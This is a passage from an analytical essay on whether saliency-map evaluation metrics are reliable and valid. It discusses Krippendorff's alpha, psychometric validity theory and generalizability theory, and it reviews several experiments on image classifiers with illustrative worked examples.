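This is consistent with the bound, because 0.89 is below the new limit of 1. The pass mark raised the limit, but it also removed the difference between maps 1 and 2 and between maps 3 and 4, so $\mathrm{corr}(T,Y)$ fell from 1 to 0.89.

Linacre (1996), in *True-Score Reliability or Rasch Validity?*, found the paradox in a simulation. He gave a 40-question test to 1,000 simulated groups of 114 people, with a different spread of ability in each group, and correlated the scores with the abilities that had generated them. For most of the range, validity rose with reliability as the square-root formula predicts. It fell at very high reliabilities, which occurred in the groups with the widest spread of ability, where people at the top or bottom could differ greatly in ability but by only a few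 marks on the test.

The simulation varied the people and kept the test the same, so it doesn't show that improving a test would make it worse for a given group. Linacre also overstates the case when he writes that a perfectly reliable test acts like a single question and so has almost no validity. If ability follows a normal distribution, a single error-free question that exactly the more able half can answer correlates with ability at about 0.80.

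Lord (1954) replied to Loevinger in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that the usual correlation coefficient is inadequate for discussing the paradox. With a coefficient that allows for curved relationships, the paradox still appears, but over a smaller range. He thought people greatly exaggerated its extent in actual testing. He also argued that an overall validity coefficient is only an average of mixed information, and that the more basic question is how well a test discriminates for a specified decision about a specified person. In the example with four maps, someone who only wants to discard the worse two loses nothing by using the pass mark.

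The paradox had little effect on practice. *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* (Engelhard, 1993) reports that Harold Gulliksen discovered it in 1945 but left it out of his 1950 textbook, and that Tucker accepted the theory but still thought it safer for reliabilities to be too high than too low. Tucker's advice seems sensible for saliency metrics too, as long as the designer gets the extra consistency by reducing noise. Coarser scores, or a bonus that every rerun repeats, would also raise the reliability coefficient.

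### Can there be validity without reliability?

Pamela Moss asked in the title of a 1994 article on educational assessment whether there can be validity without reliability. She was considering assessments such as portfolios, where readers discuss varied pieces of a student's work and re-examine them when they disagree. Two readers who disagree at first may reach a well-supported judgement together, even though a reliability coefficient based on their first opinions would be low.

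Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, argues that whether validity is possible without reliability depends on what reliability means. It is possible if reliability means only certain coefficients, such as the correlation between raters or KR-20 (a measure of consistency among test items scored right or wrong). These coefficients suit only some problems. But if reliability means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended inference, validity requires it. Someone who accepts weak evidence uncritically may still reach a correct conclusion, but only by luck, and Mislevy doesn't count that as valid.

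His second answer is hard to dispute, but it is nearly true by definition, since credible evidence for an inference is a large part of what many theorists mean by validity. It doesn't help Tomsett and colleagues much, because their checks are coefficients. Suppose a researcher works out by hand how a small network reaches its output and finds that a saliency map matches. She has credible evidence about that map even if there is no agreement between images or between metrics.

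Mislevy could tie reliability to an intended inference because by then most theorists no longer treated validity as a property of tests. Borsboom and colleagues describe how the meaning of validity changed. In 1927 Truman Kelley defined it as whether a test measures what it purports to measure, which is essentially the definition that Tomsett and colleagues use for metrics. Later, psychologists thought of validity as a correlation between test scores and a criterion such as college grades. But an IQ test is meant to measure intelligence, not grades, and attempts to find a perfect measure of intelligence to use as the standard failed. Researchers who want to validate a saliency metric similarly lack a standard.

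In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed construct validity as a way around the missing standard. Researchers predict how the attribute should relate to other things they can observe, then test those predictions. If the predictions hold, they support interpreting the scores as a measure of the attribute. Samuel Messick's influential 1989 account treated validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people give to scores and the actions they base on them. Shepard (2016) defends the focus on use, arguing that a test's purpose always shapes its design, so validation should examine particular uses. By this standard, a saliency metric might be valid for choosing a method for general use but invalid for judging the map of one patient's scan.

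Borsboom and colleagues object that a "valid" interpretation is simply a true one, so the word adds nothing. They would rather call a test valid for an attribute if its scores measure that attribute. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a stricter definition, under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Whether a test is valid is a separate question from how researchers find out, just as whether a statement is true is separate from how anyone verifies it. Researchers still disagree about the definition, and Zumbo (2023) lists eleven definitions or descriptions of validity.

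How reliable a valid metric must be depends on the definition of validity. Under the causal definition, it needs very little reliability. A metric with a reliability of 0.05 would be valid if fidelity existed and had some effect on the scores. The edge metric would be invalid even with a reliability of 1, because fidelity has no effect on its scores. If validity depends on use, the required reliability does too. A researcher who averages over thousands of images can tolerate much more random error than a doctor with one scan.

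Reliability only sets an upper limit on validity. For any kind of repetition a researcher chooses, a metric's correlation with a fixed fact about the maps can't exceed the square root of its reliability under that repetition. A perfect correlation therefore requires perfect reliability, and scores that are pure noise are useless under every definition of reliability. Between those extremes, a researcher can use the limit to reject a claim that a noisy metric is highly valid, but she can't use it to choose between metrics by their reliability. A metric with a reliability of 0.25 could correlate with fidelity at 0.5, while one with a reliability of 1 correlates at 0.1.

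## The first view: check reliability because validity cannot be checked

Tomsett and colleagues argue that researchers who can't test a metric's validity can still test whether its results are consistent, because that test requires only the scores. If the scores are very inconsistent, researchers have a reason to distrust the metric, even if they disagree about what the correct map looks like.

Suppose a hospital chooses SHAP because it had the highest average AOPC on past scans. If AOPC ranks SHAP first on one scan and last on another, with no visible pattern, SHAP may not be the best choice for the next patient, whatever AOPC measures. Checking whether the rankings are consistent takes little extra computation because it reuses scores the hospital already has.

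### Images as raters

Tomsett and colleagues compare the evaluation of saliency methods to a psychological assessment in which several raters each give a person the same set of tests. The network is the person, the saliency methods are the tests, each image is a rater who administers all of them, and the metric provides the scores. They call the analogy imperfect. Its weakest part is probably treating images as raters, since raters are supposed to be interchangeable and images may not be.

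The analogy turns a metric's results into a table with one row per image and one column per saliency method. Tomsett and colleagues run three checks on it:

- Inter-rater reliability: does the metric rank the saliency methods in the same order on every image?
- Inter-method reliability: do the scores of different saliency methods rise and fall together from image to image?
- Internal consistency: do two metrics give similar scores to the maps from one saliency method?

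Psychologists usually count agreement between different measures of one trait as evidence of validity, so the internal consistency check requires evidence of validity as well as reliability.

Tomsett and colleagues skipped test-retest reliability because their saliency methods and network are deterministic. But that reason doesn't apply to a metric that fills pixels with random colours. Repeating that metric would have shown how much its scores vary from run to run.

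### Krippendorff's alpha

A simple way to check a metric's consistency across images would be to look at the variance of its scores. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a high variance may be harmless, because some images could be harder to explain than others. They therefore compare rankings, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the ranks that the same saliency method gets on different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings are random, and negative if they disagree systematically.

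The calculation needs a measure of how far apart two ranks are. The usual one for ordered data, which *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) sets out, counts the ratings that lie between them. When every image ranks every method and there are no ties, this amounts to using the squared difference between the ranks. Take three images and three methods, with made-up ranks:

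| | Gradient | SHAP | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each method has three pairs of images to compare. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 1 for the gradient, 1, 1 and 4 for SHAP, and 1, 0 and 1 for deep Taylor. They add up to 10 over nine pairs, so $D_o$ is 1.11. For $D_e$, we pair all nine ranks in the table with each other, ignoring which method they belong to. The squared differences for these 36 pairs add up to 54, so $D_e$ is 1.5. Alpha is then $1 - 1.11/1.5$, or 0.26.

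If we add an edge detector that comes fourth on every image, it adds three pairs with no disagreement, so $D_o$ falls to 0.833, and the extra rank raises $D_e$ to 2.727. Alpha rises to 0.69, although the other three methods' ranks are unchanged. A researcher can therefore raise alpha a lot by including one obviously bad method.

With many images and no ties, alpha is the Spearman correlation between two images' rankings of the saliency methods, averaged over all pairs of images. With only two methods, if one of them wins on a share $p$ of the images, alpha is $(2p-1)^2$. An alpha of 0.65 then means the same method wins on about 90% of images, and 0.13 means it wins on about 68%.

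Tomsett and colleagues write that people often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, but they give no source. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* gives the conventional thresholds as 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong claims, and *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) attributes the 0.667 threshold to Krippendorff. These conventions apply to raters who judge the same material, and human raters often fall below them too. The reviewers in the biomarker paper reached 0.443 when they scored three systems.

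### The experiment on CIFAR-10

Tomsett and colleagues trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 86% test accuracy. They made maps for all 10,000 test images with their four saliency methods and the edge detector. For AOPC, they replaced up to 100 single pixels, about a tenth of the image, with either the dataset mean or random colours. For F, they perturbed only 100 randomly chosen pixel positions, the same ones in every image, because using all 1,024 would have taken too long. The F scores are therefore estimates, and some of their inconsistency may come from the sampling.

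These are the alphas for F and for AOPC after 20 and 100 replacements:

| | Mean, with edge detector | Random, with edge detector | Mean, without | Random, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

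The best alpha, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is that high partly because MoRF reliably ranks the edge detector low. Without the edge detector, the best alpha is 0.37. Random colours lower alpha for MoRF, and Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness causes this. But random colours raise alpha for LeRF, which they find difficult to explain.

The inter-method correlations were higher. Averaged over pairs of saliency methods, they ran from 0.13, for F with random colours, to 0.67, for MoRF with 100 pixels and the dataset mean, both without the edge detector. So the same images tended to get high MoRF scores whichever saliency method was used, even though the best method varied from image to image. Part of this consistency may be unrelated to the maps. If the network's output for an image drops sharply whichever pixels are removed, every saliency method will get a high MoRF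 score on it. Frog images may be an example, since their maps generally scored better than those of other classes on MoRF and worse on LeRF, though they also scored better on F.

Internal consistency was poor. The correlation between F and MoRF across images was 0.34 for gradient maps, 0.24 for deep Taylor, 0.11 for gradient times input and 0.00 for SHAP. Even two versions of MoRF that replace the same pixels in the same order, one with random colours and the other with the dataset mean, correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

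A good map has a high MoRF score and a low LeRF score, so the two metrics should correlate negatively if they agree about fidelity. The reported correlations are positive, ranging from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. Unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed the LeRF scores first, which they don't mention, 0.77 means that the SHAP maps with the best MoRF scores tended to have the worst LeRF scores. They also present the small negative correlations between F and LeRF, from −0.09 to −0.22, as a further sign of disagreement, although these two metrics should also correlate negatively if they agree.

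The average ranking of the methods also reversed between MoRF and LeRF. With the dataset mean, gradient times input came first under MoRF and last under LeRF. One cause is that LeRF gives better scores to edge-like maps, as described earlier. Tomsett and colleagues found another. Gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores, and LeRF removes those pixels first. On 59% of the test images, the network was already more than 99% confident, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise its output. Both methods did worse than a random order under LeRF, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less. This diagnosis seems more useful than any of the alphas, because researchers can look for the same fault in other networks.

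Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and they describe the experiment as an illustration that saliency metrics *can* be unreliable, not as proof that all of them are. They advise users to run the checks on their own data and model, and developers to compare new metrics with old ones and look for ways to trick them. They also advise against relying on a single metric.

### Screening metrics by alpha

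*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, by Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, extended the work to 14 saliency methods and eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Its metrics include deletion, insertion, Sensitivity-n and Impact Coverage. Sensitivity-n removes random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates the fall in output with the total relevance of those pixels. Impact Coverage adds a patch designed to change the network's answer, then measures how well the most relevant pixels overlap with the patch.

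Most alphas were again low. They were highest for small greyscale images of digits and clothing, and insertion did badly on nearly every dataset. Impact Coverage, which the researchers could calculate only for large images, had the highest values of all. It also has the firmest outside standard, because the researchers know where they put the patch. The high values and the firm standard may coincide by chance, since the metric also favours coarse maps that cover whole regions.

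The results differ from the CIFAR-10 experiment in two ways. Gevaert and colleagues found that changing the replacement value generally made little difference to alpha. They also found strong negative correlations between the MoRF and LeRF versions of the same metric, which indicate agreement under their formulas, and they advise computing only one of the two to save time. Tomsett and colleagues had concluded that MoRF and LeRF measure different things. One possible reason is that Gevaert and colleagues used the network's raw outputs, while Tomsett and colleagues used probabilities. Removing a negative pixel can barely raise a probability of 0.99, but a raw output has no upper limit.

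Gevaert and colleagues also ran something close to the missing test-retest check. They calculated Sensitivity-n 100 times for each of 256 images and compared the variation between runs with the variation between images. On large images, a version that removes whole segments instead of scattered pixels had a much better signal-to-noise ratio and a higher alpha. So random error in the metric probably accounts for some of the low alpha. Less noise doesn't show that the segment version measures fidelity better. Scoring by segments also changes what is measured, because a map can highlight the right region without highlighting the right pixels.

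They recommend using alpha to choose metrics. In an example on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they ran every metric on 64 images and discarded any with an alpha below 0.3. Among metrics that duplicated each other, they then kept only the one with the highest alpha. The 0.3 cut-off is lenient compared with 0.65, and MoRF with the dataset mean on CIFAR-10 would have passed it.

The remaining metrics still gave conflicting results. Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from a network's last convolutional layer, scored better than a version of SHAP on most of them but clearly worse on two. One of those two removes segments in order of relevance, and the other counts how many pixels must be removed before the network's prediction changes. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that both kinds of map may contain useful information. They leave the choice to the developer, who might prefer Grad-CAM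 because it takes much less computation. Screening by alpha had removed the noisiest metrics, but it gave no reason to trust one remaining metric over another.

### Changing the network to raise alpha

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise alpha by changing the network rather than the metrics. They suspected that the networks behave erratically because the metrics use images with black or blurred patches, which look nothing like the training data. If so, training a network on such images should make the rankings more consistent.

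They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on five datasets: birds, cars, aircraft, colonoscopy images and human embryos. They tried three changes to the training, separately and in every combination:

- adding images with parts masked or blurred in the way the metrics do it;
- adding adversarial images, with tiny changes designed to mislead the network;
- using focal loss, a training objective that puts less weight on easy examples and so makes the network less overconfident.

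Including the baseline of ordinary training, there were eight settings. In each one, they scored 12 saliency methods with eight metrics on 100 to 200 images per dataset.

The three changes together raised alpha by 0.08 on average across datasets and metrics. Masked images alone raised it by 0.06 and focal loss alone by 0.03, while adversarial images alone lowered it by 0.01. Individual results varied widely around these averages. For cars, masked images and focal loss together raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for a metric that hides what the map marks as important, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for a metric that hides what the map marks as unimportant.

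When a metric ranks saliency methods more consistently, researchers need fewer images to compare them. On the bird photographs, Gomez and Mouchère compared four methods that work by altering the image. The deletion metric ranked RISE first on about 60% of images with ordinary training, and on more than 80% with masked images and focal loss. In the group of methods that includes Grad-CAM, the same change in training reduced the share of images needed to find the full set's top-ranked method from 47% to 29% on average. This calculation measures how quickly a researcher can find the method the metric ranks first, but it can't test whether that ranking is right.

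Of the three follow-up studies, this one comes closest to linking a higher alpha with validity. On masked car photographs, the network's accuracy rose from 56% to 69% after training with masked images and focal loss. When Gomez and Mouchère gradually increased the weight of masked images in training, alpha tended to rise for five of the eight metrics on the car dataset. Both results support their suspicion that unfamiliar images cause some of the inconsistency. The results also make it more plausible that a fall in output reflects lost evidence, because the patch itself disrupts the network less.

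That support is indirect and applies to a different network. A hospital that already uses an ordinarily trained classifier wants to know which maps explain that classifier, and benchmark results from a retrained one may not apply. Retraining with all three changes also lowered accuracy on unaltered bird photographs from 77% to 70%. Gomez and Mouchère did not test whether the maps with the highest scores were more faithful, and they left the agreement between metrics to future work.

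### A high alpha on mosaics

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, by Fresz, Loercher and Huber, reports much higher alphas for metrics that remove no pixels. Each test image is a mosaic of four photographs, two from a target class and two from other classes. If the network can tell the classes apart, its evidence for "cat" should lie in the cat photographs, so a good map should put its positive relevance there. Precision is the share of positive relevance that falls on the target photographs. Other metrics also use negative relevance, which should fall on the remaining photographs.

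The researchers built 200 mosaics of cats and sports cars, 200 of two similar breeds of mountain dog, and used 10,000 existing mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested two networks, ResNet50 and the smaller VGG11. With eight saliency methods, the alphas for precision were:

| | ResNet50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Mountain dogs | 0.25 | 0.14 |

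Precision gives consistent rankings for cats and cars, where its assumption is most plausible, and inconsistent rankings for dogs that share most of their features. This looks like the pattern a valid metric would produce.

For four of the methods, Fresz and colleagues could also calculate sensitivity, which they define as the positive relevance on the target photographs divided by all the relevance there, positive and negative. On ResNet50, the alpha for sensitivity was 0.89 for cats and cars, 0.85 for ImageNet and 0.98 for mountain dogs. They acknowledge that the metric's assumption probably fails on the mountain dog mosaics, which had the highest alpha.

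The formula suggests why. Suppose a map puts one unit of positive relevance on the correct dog, nine units on the wrong dog, and no negative relevance anywhere. Its precision is 0.1, but its sensitivity is 1 because there is no negative relevance on the target photographs. One of the four methods, B-cos, gives almost no negative relevance, so it should score near the top on sensitivity in almost every mosaic, wherever it puts the positive relevance. For the same reason, it should score near the bottom on specificity, the corresponding measure for the other photographs, which also had an alpha of 0.96 on the mountain dogs. Both metrics are probably consistent there because they reflect how each method balances positive and negative scores, which is a stable feature of the method but has little to do with whether a map marks the right dog.

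Fresz and colleagues still treat the higher alphas of sensitivity and the other additional metrics as an advantage over precision. This inference fails for the same reason it would for the hypothetical edge metric. They do recommend using several metrics together, and they warn that a map marking a single pixel would get perfect scores without being useful.

High correlations between methods were no better as a sign of quality. On the mountain dogs, precision scores for Grad-CAM and a close variant had a correlation near 1 when all the saliency methods scored badly. On cats and cars, where the methods scored well, the highest correlation between any two was 0.54. Fresz and colleagues conclude that some methods fail on the same images.

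This study provides some evidence that precision is valid, but that evidence doesn't come from alpha. Before running the experiment, Fresz and colleagues predicted that scores would be close to perfect for cats and cars and close to random for the mountain dogs. Precision was much lower for the dogs than for cats and cars, with ImageNet in between. There is no obvious reason why a measure that tracked only the sharpness of a map would follow that order.

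### The checks in 2026

Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues for the claim that no single metric is authoritative, and they advise researchers to use several and report the disagreements, which matches the original recommendation. But they also attribute to the 2019 paper the finding that a method ranked highest by one metric is "often ranked lowest by another". The paper shows a clear case of this, gradient times input under MoRF and LeRF with the dataset mean, but a result on a single network does not justify "often".

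*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) applies the checks to metrics for uncertainty attributions, which show the features that make a model unsure of its answer. Feature flipping had the highest inter-method reliability on a table of wine data, 0.821, but one of the lowest on handwritten digits. This difference supports Tomsett and colleagues' advice to repeat the checks for each dataset.

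Two versions of another metric, UCS, ranked the attribution methods very consistently from sample to sample, with ranking consistency values of 0.787 and 0.862 on the wine data and 0.787 and 0.847 on the digits. But for every attribution method on both datasets, their scores had almost no correlation with those of RRI, the metric the paper compared them with. Someone who checked only ranking consistency would have picked UCS as one of the best metrics in the study.

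## Whether inconsistency between images is the metric's error

Tomsett and colleagues conclude from their low alphas that the metrics were unreliable at measuring fidelity. This assumes that a good metric would rank the saliency methods in the same order on every image, which is true only if the order of the methods' actual fidelity is also the same across images. The objection below comes from working through alpha's definition, not from a published critique.

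### A perfect metric with an alpha of zero

Suppose method A gives the better map on half of the images and method B on the other half. With four images, the true fidelities might be:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's map | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B's map | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A perfect metric would give these eight scores. A ranks first on two images and second on the other two, so its rank differs in four of the six pairs of images. The same is true of B, so the observed disagreement is 4/6, or 0.667. Pooling all eight ranks gives 28 pairs, of which 16 combine a first place with a second place, so the disagreement expected by chance is 16/28, or 0.571. Alpha is $1 - 0.667/0.571$, or −0.17.

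For any even number of images $m$, split equally between A and B, the same calculation gives

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{m/(2m-2)}{m/(2m-1)} = -\frac{1}{2m-2}$$

Alpha is −0.005 with 100 images and indistinguishable from zero with 10,000. It falls just below zero because the formula, which *Metric Hub* (2026) writes out in full, never pairs a rank with itself. A researcher who saw only the alpha would discard the metric, even though none of the scores contains any error.

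Another metric might count the fewest pixels that together hold 90% of a map's relevance and rank the sparser map higher, without using the network. If A's maps are always sparser than B's, this metric ranks A first on every image and alpha is 1. If it scores A's maps 1 and B's maps 0, its correlation with the fidelities in the table is 0, because the two methods have the same average fidelity.

Both metrics would give identical scores on a rerun, so their reliability over reruns is 1 and the square-root bound rules out neither. A metric that tracks fidelity perfectly must be reliable over reruns, but it doesn't need a high alpha.

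Real saliency methods could plausibly differ in this way. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* notes that Integrated Gradients gives too little relevance to pixels whose colour is close to the baseline. With a grey baseline, the method might therefore do worse on a grey elephant than on a red car, unless fidelity is defined as the effect of turning pixels that same grey.

The same study also compared DeepSHAP, the version of SHAP used in the CIFAR-10 experiment, with DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which takes less compute. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored higher on 60% to 80% of images for most metrics. If these were the only two methods, those shares would correspond to alphas of 0.04 to 0.36. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored higher on most images for almost all metrics. Random error in one metric is unlikely to explain a reversal that appears in nearly all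 of them, but the metrics could share a bias, since most of them work by removing pixels.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists have a standard way to separate these possibilities. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972), in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, set out at book length, replaces the single error term of classical test theory with several sources of variation. Rast and Clayson (2026), in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, describe the basic case, in which several people each do several tasks. For saliency metrics, the methods take the place of the people, because they are what the researcher wants to rank, and the images take the place of the tasks. The score of method $s$ on image $i$ in run $j$ is then

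$$X_{sij} = \mu + a_s + b_i + c_{si} + e_{sij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The method effect $a_s$ is how far a method's average score is above or below $\mu$, and the image effect $b_i$ is how far an image's average score across methods is above or below $\mu$. The interaction $c_{si}$ is how much better or worse a method does on one image than expected from those two averages, and $e_{sij}$ is the error that changes from run to run. Each term has its own variance.

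The image effect can't change a ranking, because it adds the same amount to every method's score. *Beyond classical metrics*, which applies the theory to psychophysiology, counts only the interaction and residual as error when a measure is used to rank people. *Medical education assessment* adds that the variance of the items must also be counted when the actual scores matter, as they would to a hospital that accepts any map with an AOPC above 0.3. Alpha compares rankings, which removes the image effect but not the interaction.

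If a researcher averages over $n_i$ images, with $n_j$ runs on each, the reliability of the methods' ranking is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_j}}$$

With one run per image, the interaction and the error always appear together, as $\sigma_{si}^2 + \sigma_e^2$. Rast and Clayson's basic model accordingly has one residual term for both. Two metrics can therefore look identical in a table with one score per map even if one has no random error and the other has nothing else. In this made-up example, the method variance is 1 and the remaining variance is 24:

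| | All interaction | All random error |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability with one image, one run | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reliability with one image, 100 runs | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Reliability with 100 images, one run each | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Correlation between two runs on the same image | 1 | 0.04 |

The last row distinguishes the two metrics, and measuring it requires at least two runs. Collecting more images doesn't help, because the first and third rows are the same for both metrics. Tomsett and colleagues resampled their images 10,000 times and got an interval of 0.03 to 0.05 for F's alpha of 0.04. An interval this narrow shows that the estimate is precise, but not why alpha is low.

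### What to repeat

Researchers can repeat different parts of the procedure, and the variation they find has a different source in each case.

| What changes | What stays the same | Source of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement colours | Image, network, map | Metric |
| Pixels sampled for F | Image, network, map | Metric |
| Random samples in SHAP or LIME | Image, network | Saliency method |
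| Network, retrained from a new random start | Image | Network |

Redrawing the colours is the most direct test of the metric, because the map and its fidelity stay the same. Gevaert and colleagues come closest to this by repeating Sensitivity-n 100 times, but they compared the noise with a total variance that includes variance between images. If images vary a lot in difficulty, the noise can be a small share of the total and still be larger than the differences between saliency methods on any one image. To learn whether noise changes the rankings, researchers would have to repeat the metric for several methods on each image and compare the noise with the differences between those methods.

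LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, so running it again gives a slightly different map. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports the same kind of variation in its own sampling-based method. With 100 samples, the random variation in one component of the explanation is about 8% of the feature's importance. If a new map has different fidelity, the metric should give it a different score, and that change should be attributed to noise in the saliency method rather than to error in the metric.

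Retraining the network also changes the quantity being measured, since fidelity is agreement with a particular network. A researcher who wants to recommend a method for all networks of one design should count the variation between retrained networks as error, but a hospital that uses one fixed network should not.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, AOPC with the dataset mean gives the same scores on every rerun, so random error can't explain why its best alpha without the edge detector was only 0.37. All of that inconsistency comes from interaction between saliency methods and images. The lower alpha with random colours may partly reflect random error, although random colours also change what the metric measures.

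F is probably much noisier. Tomsett and colleagues calculated each score from 100 pixels, and every method's average score was close to zero. By the usual formula, a near-zero correlation across 100 points has a standard error of about 0.1. Because the methods share the same 100 pixels, some of that error may cancel when we compare them, but the rest could easily reorder methods with similar scores. For F, the original diagnosis may be largely right.

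Even a pure interaction may not reflect a real difference in fidelity. For example, LeRF gave gradient times input and SHAP poor scores mainly on images where the network was already confident. Repeating the test would give the same pattern, so it would count as interaction in generalizability theory, but it seems to come mostly from the metric. Repetition can identify random error, but it can't distinguish real differences in fidelity from a bias that varies between images.

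### Images that lose output under any removal

The inter-method check has the opposite problem, because it can make a metric look more consistent than it is. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* expects a metric's consistency not to depend on the saliency method, since the network is the same throughout. But fragile images, on which the output collapses whichever pixels someone removes, get a high AOPC under every method. A made-up example with two methods shows how far this can go:

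| AOPC | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A's map | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B's map | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Both methods' scores rise from image 1 to image 4, so their rank correlation is 1, the highest possible inter-method reliability. Subtracting the score for a random order leaves A with +0.05, −0.05, +0.05 and −0.05, and B with the reverse, so the correlation becomes −1. The original correlation came only from differences in how fragile the images were. Alpha for the same table is −0.17, as in the first example, because each method does better on two images.

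In the model above, inter-method correlation is high when the image effect is large relative to the interaction and error, regardless of the maps' quality. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since inter-method correlations were much higher for MoRF than for F. Doubling every fall in output doubles AOPC but leaves F unchanged, so F is much less sensitive to how fragile an image is. F's extra noise would also lower its correlations, so the comparison doesn't establish that the image effect caused the difference.

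Tomsett and colleagues already had the data for a better test. They scored 100 random pixel orders for every image and subtracted the average random score when they plotted AOPC. Subtracting each image's own random score before calculating the inter-method correlations would have removed much of the effect of fragility. If the correlations stayed high, something else would have to explain them, such as images on which every saliency method actually produces a worse map.

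### What averaging does

A very low alpha is compatible with a stable ranking over a whole dataset. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts how reliability changes when a test gets longer. If one image gives a reliability of $r$, the average over $k$ images has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

This is the formula for $G$ with one run per image, rewritten in terms of $r$. Averaging leaves the method variance as it is and divides the rest by $k$. Alpha can take the place of $r$ here because, with many images and no ties, it is the average rank correlation between two images. Starting from F's alpha of 0.04, the formula gives:

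| Images | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average ranking | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The 0.81 is roughly the correlation to expect between the methods' average ranks on two separate sets of 100 images. Tomsett and colleagues used 10,000 images, so another test set of the same kind should produce almost the same average ranking. Their warning that global scores are an unreliable guide to future images is fair for a single image, but not for the average over many. Gevaert and colleagues respond to low alphas by recommending statistical tests over many images for any conclusion about a dataset, which fits this distinction.

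If $r$ is 0, the formula gives 0 for any number of images. This is the right result for the first example, where neither A nor B is better on average, so no amount of data should produce a stable winner.

Alpha is only a rough guide to how many images a comparison needs. Gomez and Mouchère estimated the share of their images required to keep the same top-ranked method with 95% probability. For the four methods that work by altering the image, training the network with masked images and focal loss raised alpha by 0.11 on average, but the required share rose from 70% to 76%. Training with adversarial images and focal loss lowered alpha by 0.01, and the share fell to 55%. Alpha reflects the whole ranking, whereas identifying the top-ranked method depends mainly on how far it is ahead of the second-ranked one.

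Averaging also does not remove bias. The metric that scores sparse maps higher would still do so however many images were used. The edge detector's good LeRF score is misleading, but its confidence interval is already so narrow that it is hard to see on the graph. More images would narrow the interval further without correcting the score.

### Choosing a method for the next image

Defenders of alpha can reply that many users don't care where the inconsistency comes from. Fresz and colleagues, in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, argue that if a metric ranks the methods the same way on most test images, it will very probably do so on new ones, which makes it easier to choose a method in advance. Tomsett and colleagues likewise take a low alpha to mean that rankings on future images are largely unpredictable. They are right when the purpose is to choose a method in advance. In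 the first example, a doctor who always uses method A gets the better map on half of her scans, which is no better than she would do by tossing a coin. The perfect metric can't help her choose one method for every scan, because neither method is better on most of them.

She doesn't have to choose one method in advance, though. AOPC and F can score individual maps, so she could run both methods on each new scan and keep the map that scores better. With the perfect metric she would choose correctly every time, despite an alpha of about zero, but with a metric whose inconsistency was all random error she would do barely better than guessing. The cause of a low alpha therefore matters a great deal to her, even though a low alpha is a good reason not to rely on one method.

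She should also look at the size of the differences, which alpha ignores. If two methods' scores differ by only 0.001 and the better method varies from scan to scan, alpha may be near zero, but the choice between them matters little. Gevaert and colleagues suggest considering the method that needs less computation when the more demanding one does better on only slightly more than half of the images.

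Random error may also be larger on some scans than on others. Rast and Clayson mainly propose letting the error variance differ between tasks and between people, because a single coefficient can hide such differences. If the method variance were 5, reliability would be 0.5 for a task with an error variance of 5 and 0.33 for one with an error variance of 10. For a metric with random colours, the doctor can check this on the scan in front of her by scoring the same two maps 20 times. If A leads by 0.30 on average and the lead varies by about 0.05 between runs, the result doesn't depend on the random colours. Either map could easily have come first in a single run if the average lead is 0.02 and varies by 0.10.

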